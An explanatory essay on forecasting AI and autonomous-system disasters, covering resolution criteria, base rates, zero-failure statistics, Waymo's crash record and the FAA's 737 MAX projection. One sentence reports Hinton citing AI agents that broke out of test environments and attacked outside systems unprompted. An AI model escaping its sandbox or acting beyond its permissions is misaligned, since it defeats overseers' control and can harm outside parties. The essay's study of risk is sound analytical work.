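# Predicting catastrophic failures of autonomous systems: methods, vivid scenarios and the limits of confidence

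## What it means to predict a specific technological disaster

A technological disaster is an event in which a machine, structure or program causes harm on a large scale, such as an airship fire or a reactor meltdown. Engineers, insurers and regulators have long tried to estimate the chance of such events. They study accident records, project how widely people will use a technology, and trace how small failures could combine into a large one. When there are too few records, they ask experts, and sometimes they write a detailed story of how things might go wrong. Many recent predictions concern autonomous systems, which are machines or programs that choose and carry out actions without a person approving each one, such as a driverless taxi or an AI agent that operates a company's computers.

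In February 2026 Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at the University of Oxford, told The Guardian that AI could meet the same fate as the airship. The German airship Hindenburg burst into flames while landing in New Jersey in 1937, film of the fire was shown around the world, and public interest in airships never recovered. "A similar moment is a real risk for AI", Wooldridge said, according to Landymore, in *Oxford Researcher Warns That AI Is Heading for a Hindenburg-Style Disaster*. He blamed commercial pressure to sell AI before it has been tested rigorously enough, and suggested that the disaster might be a deadly software update for self-driving cars or a bad AI-driven decision that brings down a major company. He returned to the theme that month in the Royal Society's *Michael Faraday Prize Lecture* (2026). By March he had gone further. RNZ's radio item *Oxford professor's AI disaster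 warning* (2026) adds an AI-driven breach of airline systems to the list, and in it he predicts that one of these disasters will happen.

Wooldridge's prediction would be hard to check. He gave no date by which the disaster should happen, so the prediction can never be proved wrong. He also gave no threshold of deaths or losses. A death toll alone would not capture what he had in mind, because part of his claim concerns how the public would react. The Hindenburg fire killed 36 people, far fewer than many airliner crashes that left aviation intact. Nor did he specify which kind of system would fail. Cars, airlines and company decisions all qualify, and Landymore reports that Wooldridge's main worry is chatbots, many of which only talk and so are not autonomous systems. He gave no probability either, and one person could read "a real risk" as 2% and another as 60%.

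In this form, Wooldridge's warning cannot be scored for accuracy or compared with an accident record. That does not make it foolish, since he has worked on AI for more than 30 years and was speaking to a newspaper.

### General and specific predictions

A general prediction says that some event in a broad class will happen, such as any AI-driven event killing at least 50 people by a given year. A specific prediction also fixes the system, cause, place or narrow date of the disaster. Wooldridge's prediction is general. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, came closer to a specific one in November 2026, when he said, "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl". Landymore (2026) explains in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"* that Hinton was picturing an AI-powered attack on energy systems that causes a massive brownout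 and takes down power grids or the world financial system for an extended period. His prediction has a deadline and a rough mechanism but no probability or threshold, so on 1 January 2028 people could still disagree about whether some regional power cut was the event he meant.

Seismologists have faced the same difficulty for decades and define prediction strictly. The United States Geological Survey (USGS) requires an earthquake prediction to specify the date and time, the location and the magnitude. *Earthquake Prediction*, a guide from the Pacific Northwest Seismic Network, adds the probability of the event and the reason for expecting it. By that standard, no scientist has ever predicted a major earthquake. USGS scientists can, however, make a general prediction by calculating the probability of a significant earthquake in a given area within a given number of years.

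A prediction can also be too general to be useful. USGS gives the example of predicting a magnitude 4 earthquake somewhere in the United States in the next 30 days, which some earthquake will always fit. PNSN points out that an unscientific prediction for a specific date may come true by chance, even though an earthquake was no more likely on that date than on any other. One correct prediction is therefore weak evidence that the forecaster's method works.

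### The rules that decide who was right

Resolution criteria are the written rules that decide whether a predicted event has happened, and their details can change the answer. Manifold, a prediction market where people bet play money, has several questions about AI disasters. In *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, each death counts as $10 million of damage, only a single incident counts, and the harm must follow directly from the AI's own decisions, actions or output. In another Manifold question, which runs to the end of 2035, deaths from self-driving cars add up over the years. A fleet that killed 1,000 people one at a time could settle the second question as "yes" even if it were safer than human drivers, but it would not settle the first that way because each death would be a separate incident.

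Other forecasting questions differ on time and blame. Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage* has a three-day window and requires the AI to be the primary cause, roughly in the sense of legal or moral fault. Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* requires a malfunction, with at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The meaning of "catastrophic" also varies. For the experts in MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, it meant harm on the order of more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. The Future Society (2026), an AI policy non-profit, reported from its 2025 Athens roundtable that definitions of "AI incidents" are inconsistent and unclear. Two people who give different odds of "an AI disaster" may therefore expect the same events but define the term differently.

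### Base rates and calibration

Forecasters usually start from a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. In *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events*, Goodwin and Wright describe a study in which more than 80% of entrepreneurs put their own chance of success at 70% or better. The base rate, in this case the survival rate for new businesses, can be as low as 33%.

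Those entrepreneurs were badly calibrated. Forecasters are well calibrated when events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply. If they give a 10% chance of rain on many days, it should rain on about a tenth of them. Goodwin and Wright distinguish calibration from another sense of "predictable", which is whether anyone can name the outcome. In their UK lottery example, a player picks one of 13,983,816 possible sets of numbers. Anyone can state the chance of a given set exactly, so the probability is perfectly calibrated, but a person who predicts that set will almost certainly be wrong.

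We can be very confident in an estimate of a tiny probability when, as in a lottery, the mechanism is known and all draws are equally likely. Neither condition holds for a disaster with a new technology, so we have to base the estimate on past cases. Goodwin and Wright observe that the more specifically one defines an event, the smaller its reference class becomes. They expect a better forecast of the number of terrorist attacks of all kinds worldwide in a year than of the number of terrorist kidnappings in a week.

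### Accidents, misuse and warnings

Deliberate misuse differs from an accident in that someone intends the harm, but public warnings often treat the two together. Hinton's brownout could come from AI systems acting on their own or from AI directed by "nefarious actors", in Landymore's paraphrase. Tangermann's *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event* discusses military targeting, bioweapons and ransomware under the same heading.

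The distinction between accidents and deliberate attacks matters to forecasters because the evidence for each differs. Accidents tend to increase with use, so records of miles driven or flights completed help predict them. Attackers choose when to act and respond to defences, so a decade without attacks may mean only that nobody capable had yet tried. AI agents blur the distinction a little. Hinton pointed to agents that broke out of their test environments and attacked outside computer systems without instructions to do so. These episodes resemble attacks but are accidents when classified by human intention.

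A forecast also differs from a warning, which is meant to prevent what it describes. In *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*, Hinton told Kennedy (2026) that there was "a significant chance" of AI exterminating humanity, but immediately added that people could still do a lot to prevent it. If people listen and nothing happens, he has not necessarily been proved wrong, but anyone whose prediction fails could make the same defence. Forecasters can avoid this problem by stating whether they mean the probability of disaster if everyone carries on as now or the probability after allowing for how people will respond. Only the second can be checked directly, because the world in which everyone carries on as now may never exist.

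Such responses can come quickly. In November 2026, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, Waymo, temporarily restricted its freeway driving (Digital Journal, *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban*, 2026). If someone had forecast a deadly Waymo freeway crash that winter, the restriction would have suddenly removed most of the conditions for it, whether or not the original estimate was sound.

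### From a rate to a probability

A forecaster also needs the exposure and the accident rate to turn a record into a probability. Exposure is the amount of operation in which a failure could occur, such as miles driven, flights or agent tasks. Fortune (2026) gave Waymo's exposure in February 2026 as 127 million miles of fully autonomous driving. The accident rate is the expected number of accidents per unit of exposure or time.

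Write λ for the rate and t for the length of the period. If the rate is constant, the probability of at least one accident in the period is

P = 1 − e^(−λt)

where e is about 2.718. The reasoning runs through the chance that nothing happens. Cut the period into a large number n of short slices. The chance of an accident in any one slice is about λt/n, so the chance of getting through all of them safely is (1 − λt/n) multiplied by itself n times. As the slices shrink, that product approaches e^(−λt). Subtracting it from 1 leaves the chance of at least one accident.

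If disasters happened at an invented rate of one every 20 years, λ would be 0.05 per year. For the nine years from the start of 2027 to the end of 2035, λt = 0.45, e^(−0.45) is about 0.64, and P, the probability of at least one disaster, is about 36%. Adding up nine annual chances of 5% would give 45%, which is too high because it counts futures with two disasters twice. Over a century, the same rate gives a probability of more than 99%. An undated prediction that a disaster "will happen" is therefore a very weak claim, because any hazard with a steady rate above zero will eventually cause one.

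The formula assumes that the rate stays constant and that an accident in one slice of time does not change the chance of an accident in another. Both assumptions are reasonable for a mature technology over a short period, when similar machines do similar work in the same places. If the amount of use changes but each mile stays as dangerous as before, the forecaster can keep the formula by measuring t in miles instead of years.

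Driverless taxis in 2026 do not comfortably meet either condition. Fortune counted six US metropolitan areas with Waymo service in February. In August, The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported that the company was deploying cars to 15 US cities. The two counts use different units, but yearly exposure was clearly rising. The freeway restriction then changed the kind of miles driven as well as the number. Crashes caused by a bad software update are also not independent, because one update can reach a whole fleet at once. For that hazard, the update is a better unit of exposure, and λ becomes the expected number of disastrous updates per update released.

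### Event A and event B

Two events make the difference between general and specific predictions concrete.

- **Event A:** an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage before the end of 2035.
- **Event B:** a faulty software update makes driverless taxis crash in one US city in 2029, killing at least 50 people.

The threshold in event A comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Event B adds the missing details to one of Wooldridge's suggestions.

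Event B should be a case of event A, but whether it is depends on the resolution criteria. Manifold's single-incident question excludes traditional software bugs, so under its rules a fault in ordinary code could cause B without A. The criteria for A must also specify whether fifty deaths in separate cars count as one event or dozens. Here, A includes any fault in the software that drives an autonomous vehicle, and all the crashes from one update count as one event. B therefore cannot happen without A, so it cannot be more probable than A.

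The most obvious reduction in probability comes from specifying the date. At the invented rate of one qualifying event every 20 years, the chance of event A is 36% over nine years but 4.9% in 2029 alone.

B must also be an accident, which rules out cyberattacks and any deliberate use of AI as a weapon. It must involve driverless taxis, which rules out failures in power grids, hospitals, aircraft and military systems. B therefore leaves out several sources that forecasters in the survey rated as likelier to cause such an event than transport accidents, namely errors in critical infrastructure, cyberattacks and military systems. B also requires deaths, so a failure that caused $100 billion in losses but killed nobody no longer counts.

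B also requires that an update cause the deaths. The Star describes Waymo's cars meeting new and unexpected situations that they have no script to handle. If one of those situations led to a mass-casualty crash, B would not have happened, because no update was at fault. The single-city requirement is also stricter than it looks, since an update that killed five people in each of 15 cities would leave 75 dead and bring about A, but not B. Because a taxi carries only a few passengers, 50 deaths in one city would probably take a dozen or more fatal crashes before anyone stopped the fleet.

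The probability that A happens and a further detail C also holds is P(A) × P(C given A). The second factor is at most 1, so adding a detail can never raise the probability, even when it makes the story easier to believe. If each of the five details after the date had an even chance of being right, given the ones before it, which is a generous assumption, the 4.9% would fall to about 0.15%, or roughly 1 in 650.

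Those even chances are made up, and it is hard to replace them with estimates based on evidence. Event A resembles some recorded events, such as industrial accidents, software failures and crashes of automated vehicles, but there are no past cases of a driverless-taxi update killing 50 people in one city.

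## Estimating risk from a record with few or no disasters

Each mile a driverless taxi covers without a disaster is a little evidence that such disasters are rare. This evidence accumulates, and simple algebra gives the amount needed to support a particular claim, but claims about disasters usually need far more evidence than anyone has.

### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without an accident of some kind. If the true rate is λ per mile, the chance of such a clean run is e^(−λn), by the same reasoning as before. High rates make a clean run unlikely, so a statistician can choose a confidence level C, such as 95%, and reject every rate at which the chance of a clean run was below 1 − C. Setting e^(−λn) equal to 1 − C and solving for n gives the clean mileage needed to reject a rate of λ or higher:

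n = −ln(1 − C)/λ

After n miles without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n per mile. Statisticians call this the rule of three. At this confidence level, an airline with 1,000 flights and no crashes cannot rule out an appalling rate of about 3 crashes per 1,000 flights.

The 95% means that a statistician who always uses this rule will set the limit too low at most 5% of the time. The probability that this particular fleet is below the limit may not be 95%, because it also depends on what one believed about the fleet before seeing the record.

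*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies this reasoning to driverless cars. The death rate on US roads is about 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 2.996 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to cover without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover it. If one person died, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

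Even then, the developer would have shown only that its cars are no worse than the average human driver. Measuring their death rate to within 20% with 95% confidence would take about 96 deaths, because the relative error in a count shrinks with the square root of the count, and 1.96/√96 is about 0.2. At the human rate, 96 deaths would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years for the same test fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars go on sale. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that it may be impossible to gauge the cars' safety accurately until a great many are on the road.

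### Waymo's record in 2026

Waymo had recorded 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, close to the distance in Kalra and Paddock's best-known figure. The total was 170 million in December 2025, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026).

The evidence on injuries is strong. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers on comparable streets. For crashes causing serious injury or death, the rates are 0.01 and 0.21, or about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Three is a small count, but even its 95% upper limit, about 7.8, is less than a seventh of 58. The true count may be a little higher, because Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" in this category when it cannot get the police report. In September 2026 Waymo called its data "unequivocal", which is close to fair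 for injuries on these streets.

An outside study supports the direction of the result. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, examined federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024, counting only crashes that a person would typically have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. The gap was smaller in San Francisco, at 35%, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher. The researchers could not make this comparison for other US companies because only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. In China, Understanding AI notes, Baidu's driverless-taxi service Apollo Go has announced more than 118 million driverless miles, but the government publishes no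 crash data.

The record on deaths is much less clear. NBC Bay Area described a January 2025 collision in San Francisco as the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. That September, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a parking lot. According to Waymo's report to regulators, which appears in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a passing car then struck the motorcyclist and left the scene. In *Has Waymo Caused a Fatal Crash*, the law firm Reyes Law counted 1,434 automated-driving crashes in the federal file from June 2025 to July 2026, of which only the Tempe crash was fatal. Another death occurred in August 2026, too late for Waymo's June total. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, reported that another vehicle had thrown a pedestrian into the path of an empty Waymo.

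At the human rate, there would be about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. Waymo's cars were in at least two fatal crashes over that distance. With a count of two, the 95% upper limit on the expected number of fatal crashes is 6.3, so the data cannot rule out a death rate twice the human one, or one far below it. The comparison is also rough, because the national figure includes rural roads and freeways, where Waymo has driven little. Neither the Tempe crash nor the Dallas crash appears to have been the Waymo's fault, but leaving out blameless crashes would bias the result, because the human figure includes them. Waymo says that it has not driven enough miles to detect a difference in deaths.

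Crashes that kill many people are rarer still. No Waymo crash has killed 50 people, but by the rule of three, that record is consistent with a rate as high as about 1.1 such crashes per 100 million miles, which would mean an average of three in the distance already driven. Nobody expects a rate near that, mainly because a taxi holds only a few people, which we knew before Waymo had driven at all.

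Waiting will not help much either, because a fleet of constant size would need 60 years without a disaster to reject a rate of one every 20 years. A larger fleet would need just as long. It collects miles faster, but it must also be safer per mile to have only one disaster in 20 years.

Mileage is also a poor measure of exposure when many cars can fail at once. In early April 2026, Apollo Go's service appeared to shut down across Wuhan, and its taxis stopped all over the city, including on freeways. Understanding AI reports that several crashes seem to have resulted. Waymo's mistakes have also mostly involved stopping in the wrong place. Of 78 driverless Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag between August 2025 and March 2026, 48 began with another vehicle hitting a Waymo from behind. In one of the others, a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't cleared for freeways onto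 US 101, where it stopped in a traffic lane. An SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people complained of back pain. Because the 271.3 million miles on record come from cars driving mostly independently, they are little help in estimating the chance that a few hundred cars will make the same mistake in the same minute.

The record also covers a limited set of conditions. Waymo excludes freeways from its comparison and has not driven through appreciable snowfall in the cities it covers. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. CleanTechnica's *Why Autonomous Vehicles Need Billions of Miles Before We Can Trust the Trend Lines* (2025) treats the results as an early signal, like one from a clinical trial. That seems right for injuries but seems to overstate the evidence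 about disasters.

### Turning no events into a probability

The rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate. A forecaster who wants a single probability needs a prior, a set of beliefs about the rate held before looking at the record. The forecaster then uses the record to update those beliefs.

The oldest recipe comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. He treated every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely at the start. After n trials with k events, Laplace's rule puts the chance of an event in the next trial at

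(k + 1)/(n + 2)

The British statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a prior that gives more weight to probabilities near 0 and 1. He chose it so that the answer would not depend on whether one describes the risk as a probability, as odds or on some other scale. With a Jeffreys prior, the chance becomes

(k + ½)/(n + 1)

Event A, the AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage, makes a suitable test. Take the 15 years from 2012, when modern machine learning took off, to 2026, and count each year as a trial. No widely accepted case of event A involves a machine-learning system in that time, so k is 0 and n is 15. The same 15 clean years support all of these answers:

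| Method | Chance in 2027 | Chance by the end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed frequency | 0% | 0% |
| Jeffreys prior | 3% | 21% |
| Laplace's rule | 6% | 36% |
| 95% upper limit | 18% | 83% |

The nine-year figures assume that the forecaster updates the estimate after each further clean year. Under Laplace's rule, for example, the chance of nine more clean years is 16/17 × 17/18 × … × 24/25 = 16/25, or 64%.

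More years without a disaster would lower both estimates, but the next-year figure from Laplace's rule would stay close to twice the Jeffreys figure, because with no events the numerators are 1 and ½. The ratio would approach 1 only if disasters occurred. After ten, the numerators would be 11 and 10.5, and the choice of prior would make little difference.

Laplace's rule also gives odd results when n is small. With no trials, it gives a 50% chance of an event in the next trial, whether a trial is a day or a century. This is a reason to distrust it for very new systems, which are often the ones people ask about.

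### The limits of testing software

Engineers who certify aircraft faced a harder version of this problem decades ago. A common standard requires that a system whose failure would be catastrophic fail less than once in a billion flight hours. Under the rule of three, demonstrating that takes 3 billion failure-free hours, which is about 342,000 years on one test rig or 342 years on a thousand rigs running in parallel.

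Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argued that no statistical method avoids the very long tests needed to establish an extremely low failure rate. The most tempting shortcut, having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote, depends on the versions failing independently. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, independent failures will rarely coincide. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson in the 1980s, 27 independently written versions of one program failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Engineers would therefore have to test for independence, which at such low failure rates takes about as long as testing the whole system.

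Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian reasoning. If an observer starts with no preference among failure rates and sees the software run for a time t without failing, the chance that it survives a further time s is t/(t + s). A program that has run for ten years without failing therefore has, on this evidence alone, only an even chance of running for another ten without failing. Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence, such as a careful development process or mathematical proof, but doubted that anyone could use it to support a failure estimate as low as one in a billion.

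One can object that everyone starts out thinking some failure rates are more likely than others. Engineers may have good reason to think, for example, that a simple, well-checked program contains no dangerous fault. Conservative Bayesian inference uses such a belief without requiring the assessor to invent a complete prior. The assessor states one or two beliefs and then calculates the most pessimistic prior consistent with them.

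Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) worked through a case of this kind in *Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions*. Say the assessor gives even odds that the software has no fault able to cause the failure in question. If there is such a fault, let x be the chance of getting through one period without a failure. After one clean period, the chance of a second is

(½ + ½x²)/(½ + ½x)

The worst value of x is about 0.41, which describes software bad enough that it might well fail in the second period but good enough that it could plausibly have survived the first. At that value, the chance of surviving the second period is 83%, compared with 50% from Littlewood and Strigini's starting point. The chance of surviving any longer period never drops below the original 50%.

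Zhao and colleagues (2019) applied the method to Kalra and Paddock's problem in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. They showed that having strong grounds to expect a vehicle to be safe before road testing begins can reduce the mileage needed. This is an improvement, but the result now depends heavily on the assessor's starting belief. Even odds that a program has no dangerous fault may be reasonable for a simple shutdown switch in a nuclear plant, but they are much harder to defend for a learned driving system whose behaviour its own engineers cannot fully specify.

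Ordinary road deaths are far more frequent than one in a billion hours. At 25 miles per hour, the rate for human drivers is about 3 deaths in 10 million hours, so Waymo can hope to establish how its own rate compares by driving. Disasters that should happen less than once in decades across a whole fleet are much closer to the aircraft problem.

### Which past cases count

The table above is based on a count of machine-learning systems since 2012. Another forecaster could reasonably count something else, and this choice affects the answer as much as the prior does. Statisticians call this the reference class problem. Any future event belongs to many sets of past cases with different base rates, and the data don't determine which set is the right one.

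For event A, an obvious alternative class is automatic control in airliners. The Airbus A320, the first airliner with digital fly-by-wire controls, entered service in 1988. On two Boeing 737 MAX flights, software responded to faulty sensor readings by pushing the nose down without the pilots' approval. It brought down a Lion Air flight in 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in 2019, killing 157. That software was an autonomous system under the definition used here, so this class has two events in 39 years.

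Using a Jeffreys prior for both classes keeps the comparison fair. For k events in T years, the chance of at least one more in the next nine is

1 − (T/(T + 9))^(k + ½)

The machine-learning class gives 21% and the airliner class gives 40%.

Both classes are defensible. The machine-learning systems are more like those that people now worry about, but their record is short and contains no disasters, so much of the 21% comes from the prior. The airliner class contains real disasters, but aircraft software, unlike most AI agents, follows fixed rules and goes through certification. A forecaster could argue that this difference makes 40% too low for AI, or that 40% is too high because few AI systems are responsible for hundreds of lives at once.

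People can also dispute which events and years belong in the record. In 1994 a China Airlines crew at Nagoya struggled against an autopilot that one of them had accidentally switched to the wrong mode, and 264 people died. Investigators put much of the blame on the crew. Counting that crash raises the airliner figure to 52%. Counting all 71 years since AI became a named field in 1956 lowers the machine-learning figure to 6%, but that choice is hard to defend because for most of those years no AI system was in a position to kill anyone.

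These records therefore support a probability of roughly 20% to 40% for event A by 2035, before allowing for growth in the number of systems or changes in the size of accidents. Although that range is wide, anyone who calls the event nearly certain or absurd still needs evidence from outside these records. Waymo's record would not provide it, because driverless taxis are probably a minor source of event A.

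No past case matches event B, so it has no such range. Any estimate for B has to start with the risk of a broader class of events and then rely on judgements about how much of that risk to assign to taxis, to updates and to one city in 2029.

### When the software changes

All these methods assume that the system being forecast is the same one that produced the record. That is roughly true of a bridge or an airship from one month to the next, but Waymo's 271.3 million miles combine driving under many software releases. Waymo argues that splitting the data would weaken the statistics and that researchers routinely group versions when they study features such as automatic emergency braking. Recent miles also dominate the total because the fleet has grown so fast.

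That is a sensible way to assess whether Waymo's cars have been safer than human drivers so far, but miles driven on older releases help predict the safety of next month's software only to the extent that it behaves like those releases. In late 2025 the fleet was covering almost 15 million miles a month, so a release that had been on every car for a month would have driven about 15 million miles. If nobody had died in those miles, the upper limit from the rule of three would still be 20 deaths per 100 million miles, about 18 times the human rate.

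An autonomous vehicle's safety record usually still applies after a software update, since most of the code carries over and many updates fix known faults. But a small change can introduce a new kind of failure that could not have occurred in the miles driven before it.

Waymo tests each release against set criteria before deployment and makes a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for public roads. In conservative Bayesian inference, these checks are grounds for the starting belief that a release has no dangerous fault. They may be good grounds, but a release doesn't drive enough miles before the next one replaces it to confirm that belief.

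Updates are the better unit of exposure for this hazard, but they accumulate slowly. If a company had sent out 100 updates without a disaster, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the risk at about 3% per update, and another 100 million miles on the same release would not lower it. The company can reduce the danger by sending each update to a few cars first, so that any fault that appears quickly affects only those cars. A fault triggered only by a rare event, such as a citywide power cut, could pass that trial and reach the whole fleet.

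## Projecting accidents as systems spread and change

The range of 20% to 40% for event A comes from past years, when far fewer autonomous systems were in use. A forecaster can allow for growth by projecting exposure and the accident rate separately for each year, multiplying them and adding up the results:

m = λ₁E₁ + λ₂E₂ + … + λₙEₙ

Here E₁ and λ₁ are the first year's exposure and accident rate, and m is the expected number of accidents over the whole period. Multiplying each year's chance of no accident adds the exponents, which gives e^(−m) for the whole period, so the probability of at least one accident is 1 − e^(−m). The accident rate can now change from year to year, but the forecaster has to predict how both it and exposure will change.

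### More accidents from safer machines

A hypothetical driverless-taxi fleet covers 200 million miles in 2027 and doubles its mileage every year, while its fatal crash rate falls by 30% a year.

| Year | Miles (millions) | Fatal crashes per 100 million miles | Expected fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 200 | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| 2028 | 400 | 0.70 | 2.8 |
| 2029 | 800 | 0.49 | 3.9 |
| 2030 | 1,600 | 0.34 | 5.5 |
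| 2031 | 3,200 | 0.24 | 7.7 |

By 2031 each mile is about four times as safe as in 2027, yet the fleet has almost four times as many fatal crashes a year. Headlines about rising crashes and the company's claim that its cars were getting safer would both be accurate. At the average US rate, the same 3.2 billion miles of human driving would lead to about 35 deaths.

If exposure grows by a fraction g each year and the accident rate per unit of exposure falls by a fraction d, the expected number of accidents is multiplied by (1 + g)(1 − d). A fleet whose exposure doubles every year therefore has to halve its accident rate every year to keep the expected number of accidents level.

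Small differences between the growth in use and the improvement in safety add up over the years. Suppose that the expected number of cases of event A in 2027 is 0.05, the invented rate of one every 20 years, and that use then grows by 50% a year. If each unit of use gets 20% safer every year, the expected number of cases by the end of 2035, m, is 1.04 and the chance of event A is 65%. If each unit gets 40% safer every year, m is 0.31 and the chance is 26%. Without either trend, the chance is 36%. "AI systems" are such a mixed class that their yearly improvement would be hard to measure well enough to tell 20% from 40%.

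Exposure is usually the easier trend to project, but cumulative totals can mislead. Waymo's total mileage grew by 60% in the first half of 2026, while its monthly mileage rose much less, from almost 15 million miles in late 2025 to an average of about 17 million. Forecasters also have to guess when growth will slow, and they may get little warning, as with Waymo's sudden freeway restriction in November.

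### The 737 MAX forecast

In December 2018 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) projected future accidents for the Boeing 737 MAX, and within 14 weeks the projection could be checked against what happened. On 29 October, Lion Air flight 610 had crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff. Because of a faulty sensor, flight control software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) had pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots fought to raise it. The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation.

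The FAA issued an emergency directive on 7 November. It told pilots how to handle a runaway stabilizer, in which the tail surface that controls the plane's pitch keeps moving without a command. The directive did not mention MCAS, and most MAX pilots did not know the software existed. FAA engineers then estimated how many planes would crash if pilots had the directive but Boeing never fixed the software.

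The FAA engineers finished the analysis on 3 December, assuming that the fleet would reach 4,800 aircraft and that one crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly when MCAS activated by mistake. The House committee gives the fleet's lifetime as 30 years, while the Los Angeles Times' *FAA analysis predicted many more Boeing 737 Max crashes without a fix* gives 45. The engineers projected 15.4 more fatal crashes and 2,921 deaths, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. The FAA must issue a directive if the projection exceeds 0.02 crashes, and it had already issued one.

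The FAA let the planes keep flying. Its administrator, Stephen Dickson, later said the analysis was meant to help decide how quickly Boeing should have to fix MCAS, FlightGlobal reported. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019, and Boeing was aiming for 12 April, according to Insurance Journal (2020). In a hearing record published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2020), the FAA says that one of its managers met Boeing's chief project engineer on 13 February to sign the schedule. The next day, the FAA's head of safety described the Lion Air crash to the House committee's leaders as a "one-off". Between the two crashes, Boeing delivered nearly 150 more planes, which brought the fleet to 387.

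On 10 March 2019, MCAS responded to another faulty sensor, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after takeoff. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later.

#### How surprising was the second crash?

The House committee describes the FAA's projection as one fatal crash about every two years, but that was for a fleet of 4,800 MAXs, and fewer than 400 were flying. At the full-fleet rate, the chance of a crash in the 132 days after the Lion Air accident would have been about 17%, high enough that the second crash would look like bad luck. For the smaller fleet, the projection implied a much lower chance.

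Aircraft-years are a better measure of exposure. If 4,800 aircraft each fly for 30 years, they accumulate 144,000 aircraft-years, so 15.4 crashes means one per 9,350 aircraft-years. Between the two accidents, the fleet grew from about 240 to 387. An average of roughly 313 planes over 132 days gives 113 aircraft-years and 0.012 expected crashes. The FAA's figures therefore implied about a 1.2% chance of a crash in that time.

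This calculation is rough. A 45-year lifetime would lower the answer to 0.8%, and an average fleet of only half of 4,800 would raise it to 2.4%. On any of these assumptions, the second crash should have been very unlikely. Extending the first calculation from December to the end of July 2019, with deliveries continuing at the same pace, gives about a 3% chance of another crash before the fix. If the FAA believed its own estimates, it in effect accepted that risk.

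One crash in 113 aircraft-years is about 80 times the FAA's estimated rate, but one crash is too few to measure a rate precisely. The chance of at least one crash in that time reaches 5% when the expected number is 0.051, so at 95% confidence the data rule out any rate less than about four times the FAA's estimate. The true rate could still have been hundreds of times that estimate.

Prior beliefs also matter. Suppose that in December 2018 someone gave a 90% chance that the FAA's rate was right and a 10% chance that the true rate was 50 times higher. The higher rate implies a 45% chance of a crash in those 132 days, compared with 1.2% under the FAA's rate. After the second crash, this person should have given the higher rate a probability of about 81%.

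#### One crew in 100

If half of all crews failed to respond correctly, instead of one in 100, the crash rate would be 50 times higher. The projected lifetime total would then be 770 crashes, and the chance of another crash before the end of July 2019 would rise from 3% to about 77%. An official who saw that range would have found it much harder to let the planes keep flying.

There were reasons to doubt the 1% figure. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to a mistaken MCAS activation in a simulator, while FAA guidance allowed for about four. The pilot called the result catastrophic. The House committee found no evidence that Boeing had shared this test result with the FAA. At the December 2019 hearing, Captain Cox, an aviation expert, described the cockpit as "pandemonium", with around seven failures at once and the control column shaking loudly.

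A former FAA safety engineer told The Columbian how he once chose a similar figure for a different analysis. He asked several FAA pilots, got wildly different answers, and settled on 1 in 100 as a reasonable estimate. A result like 15.4 crashes looks precise, but it can be no more accurate than the guess about the crews.

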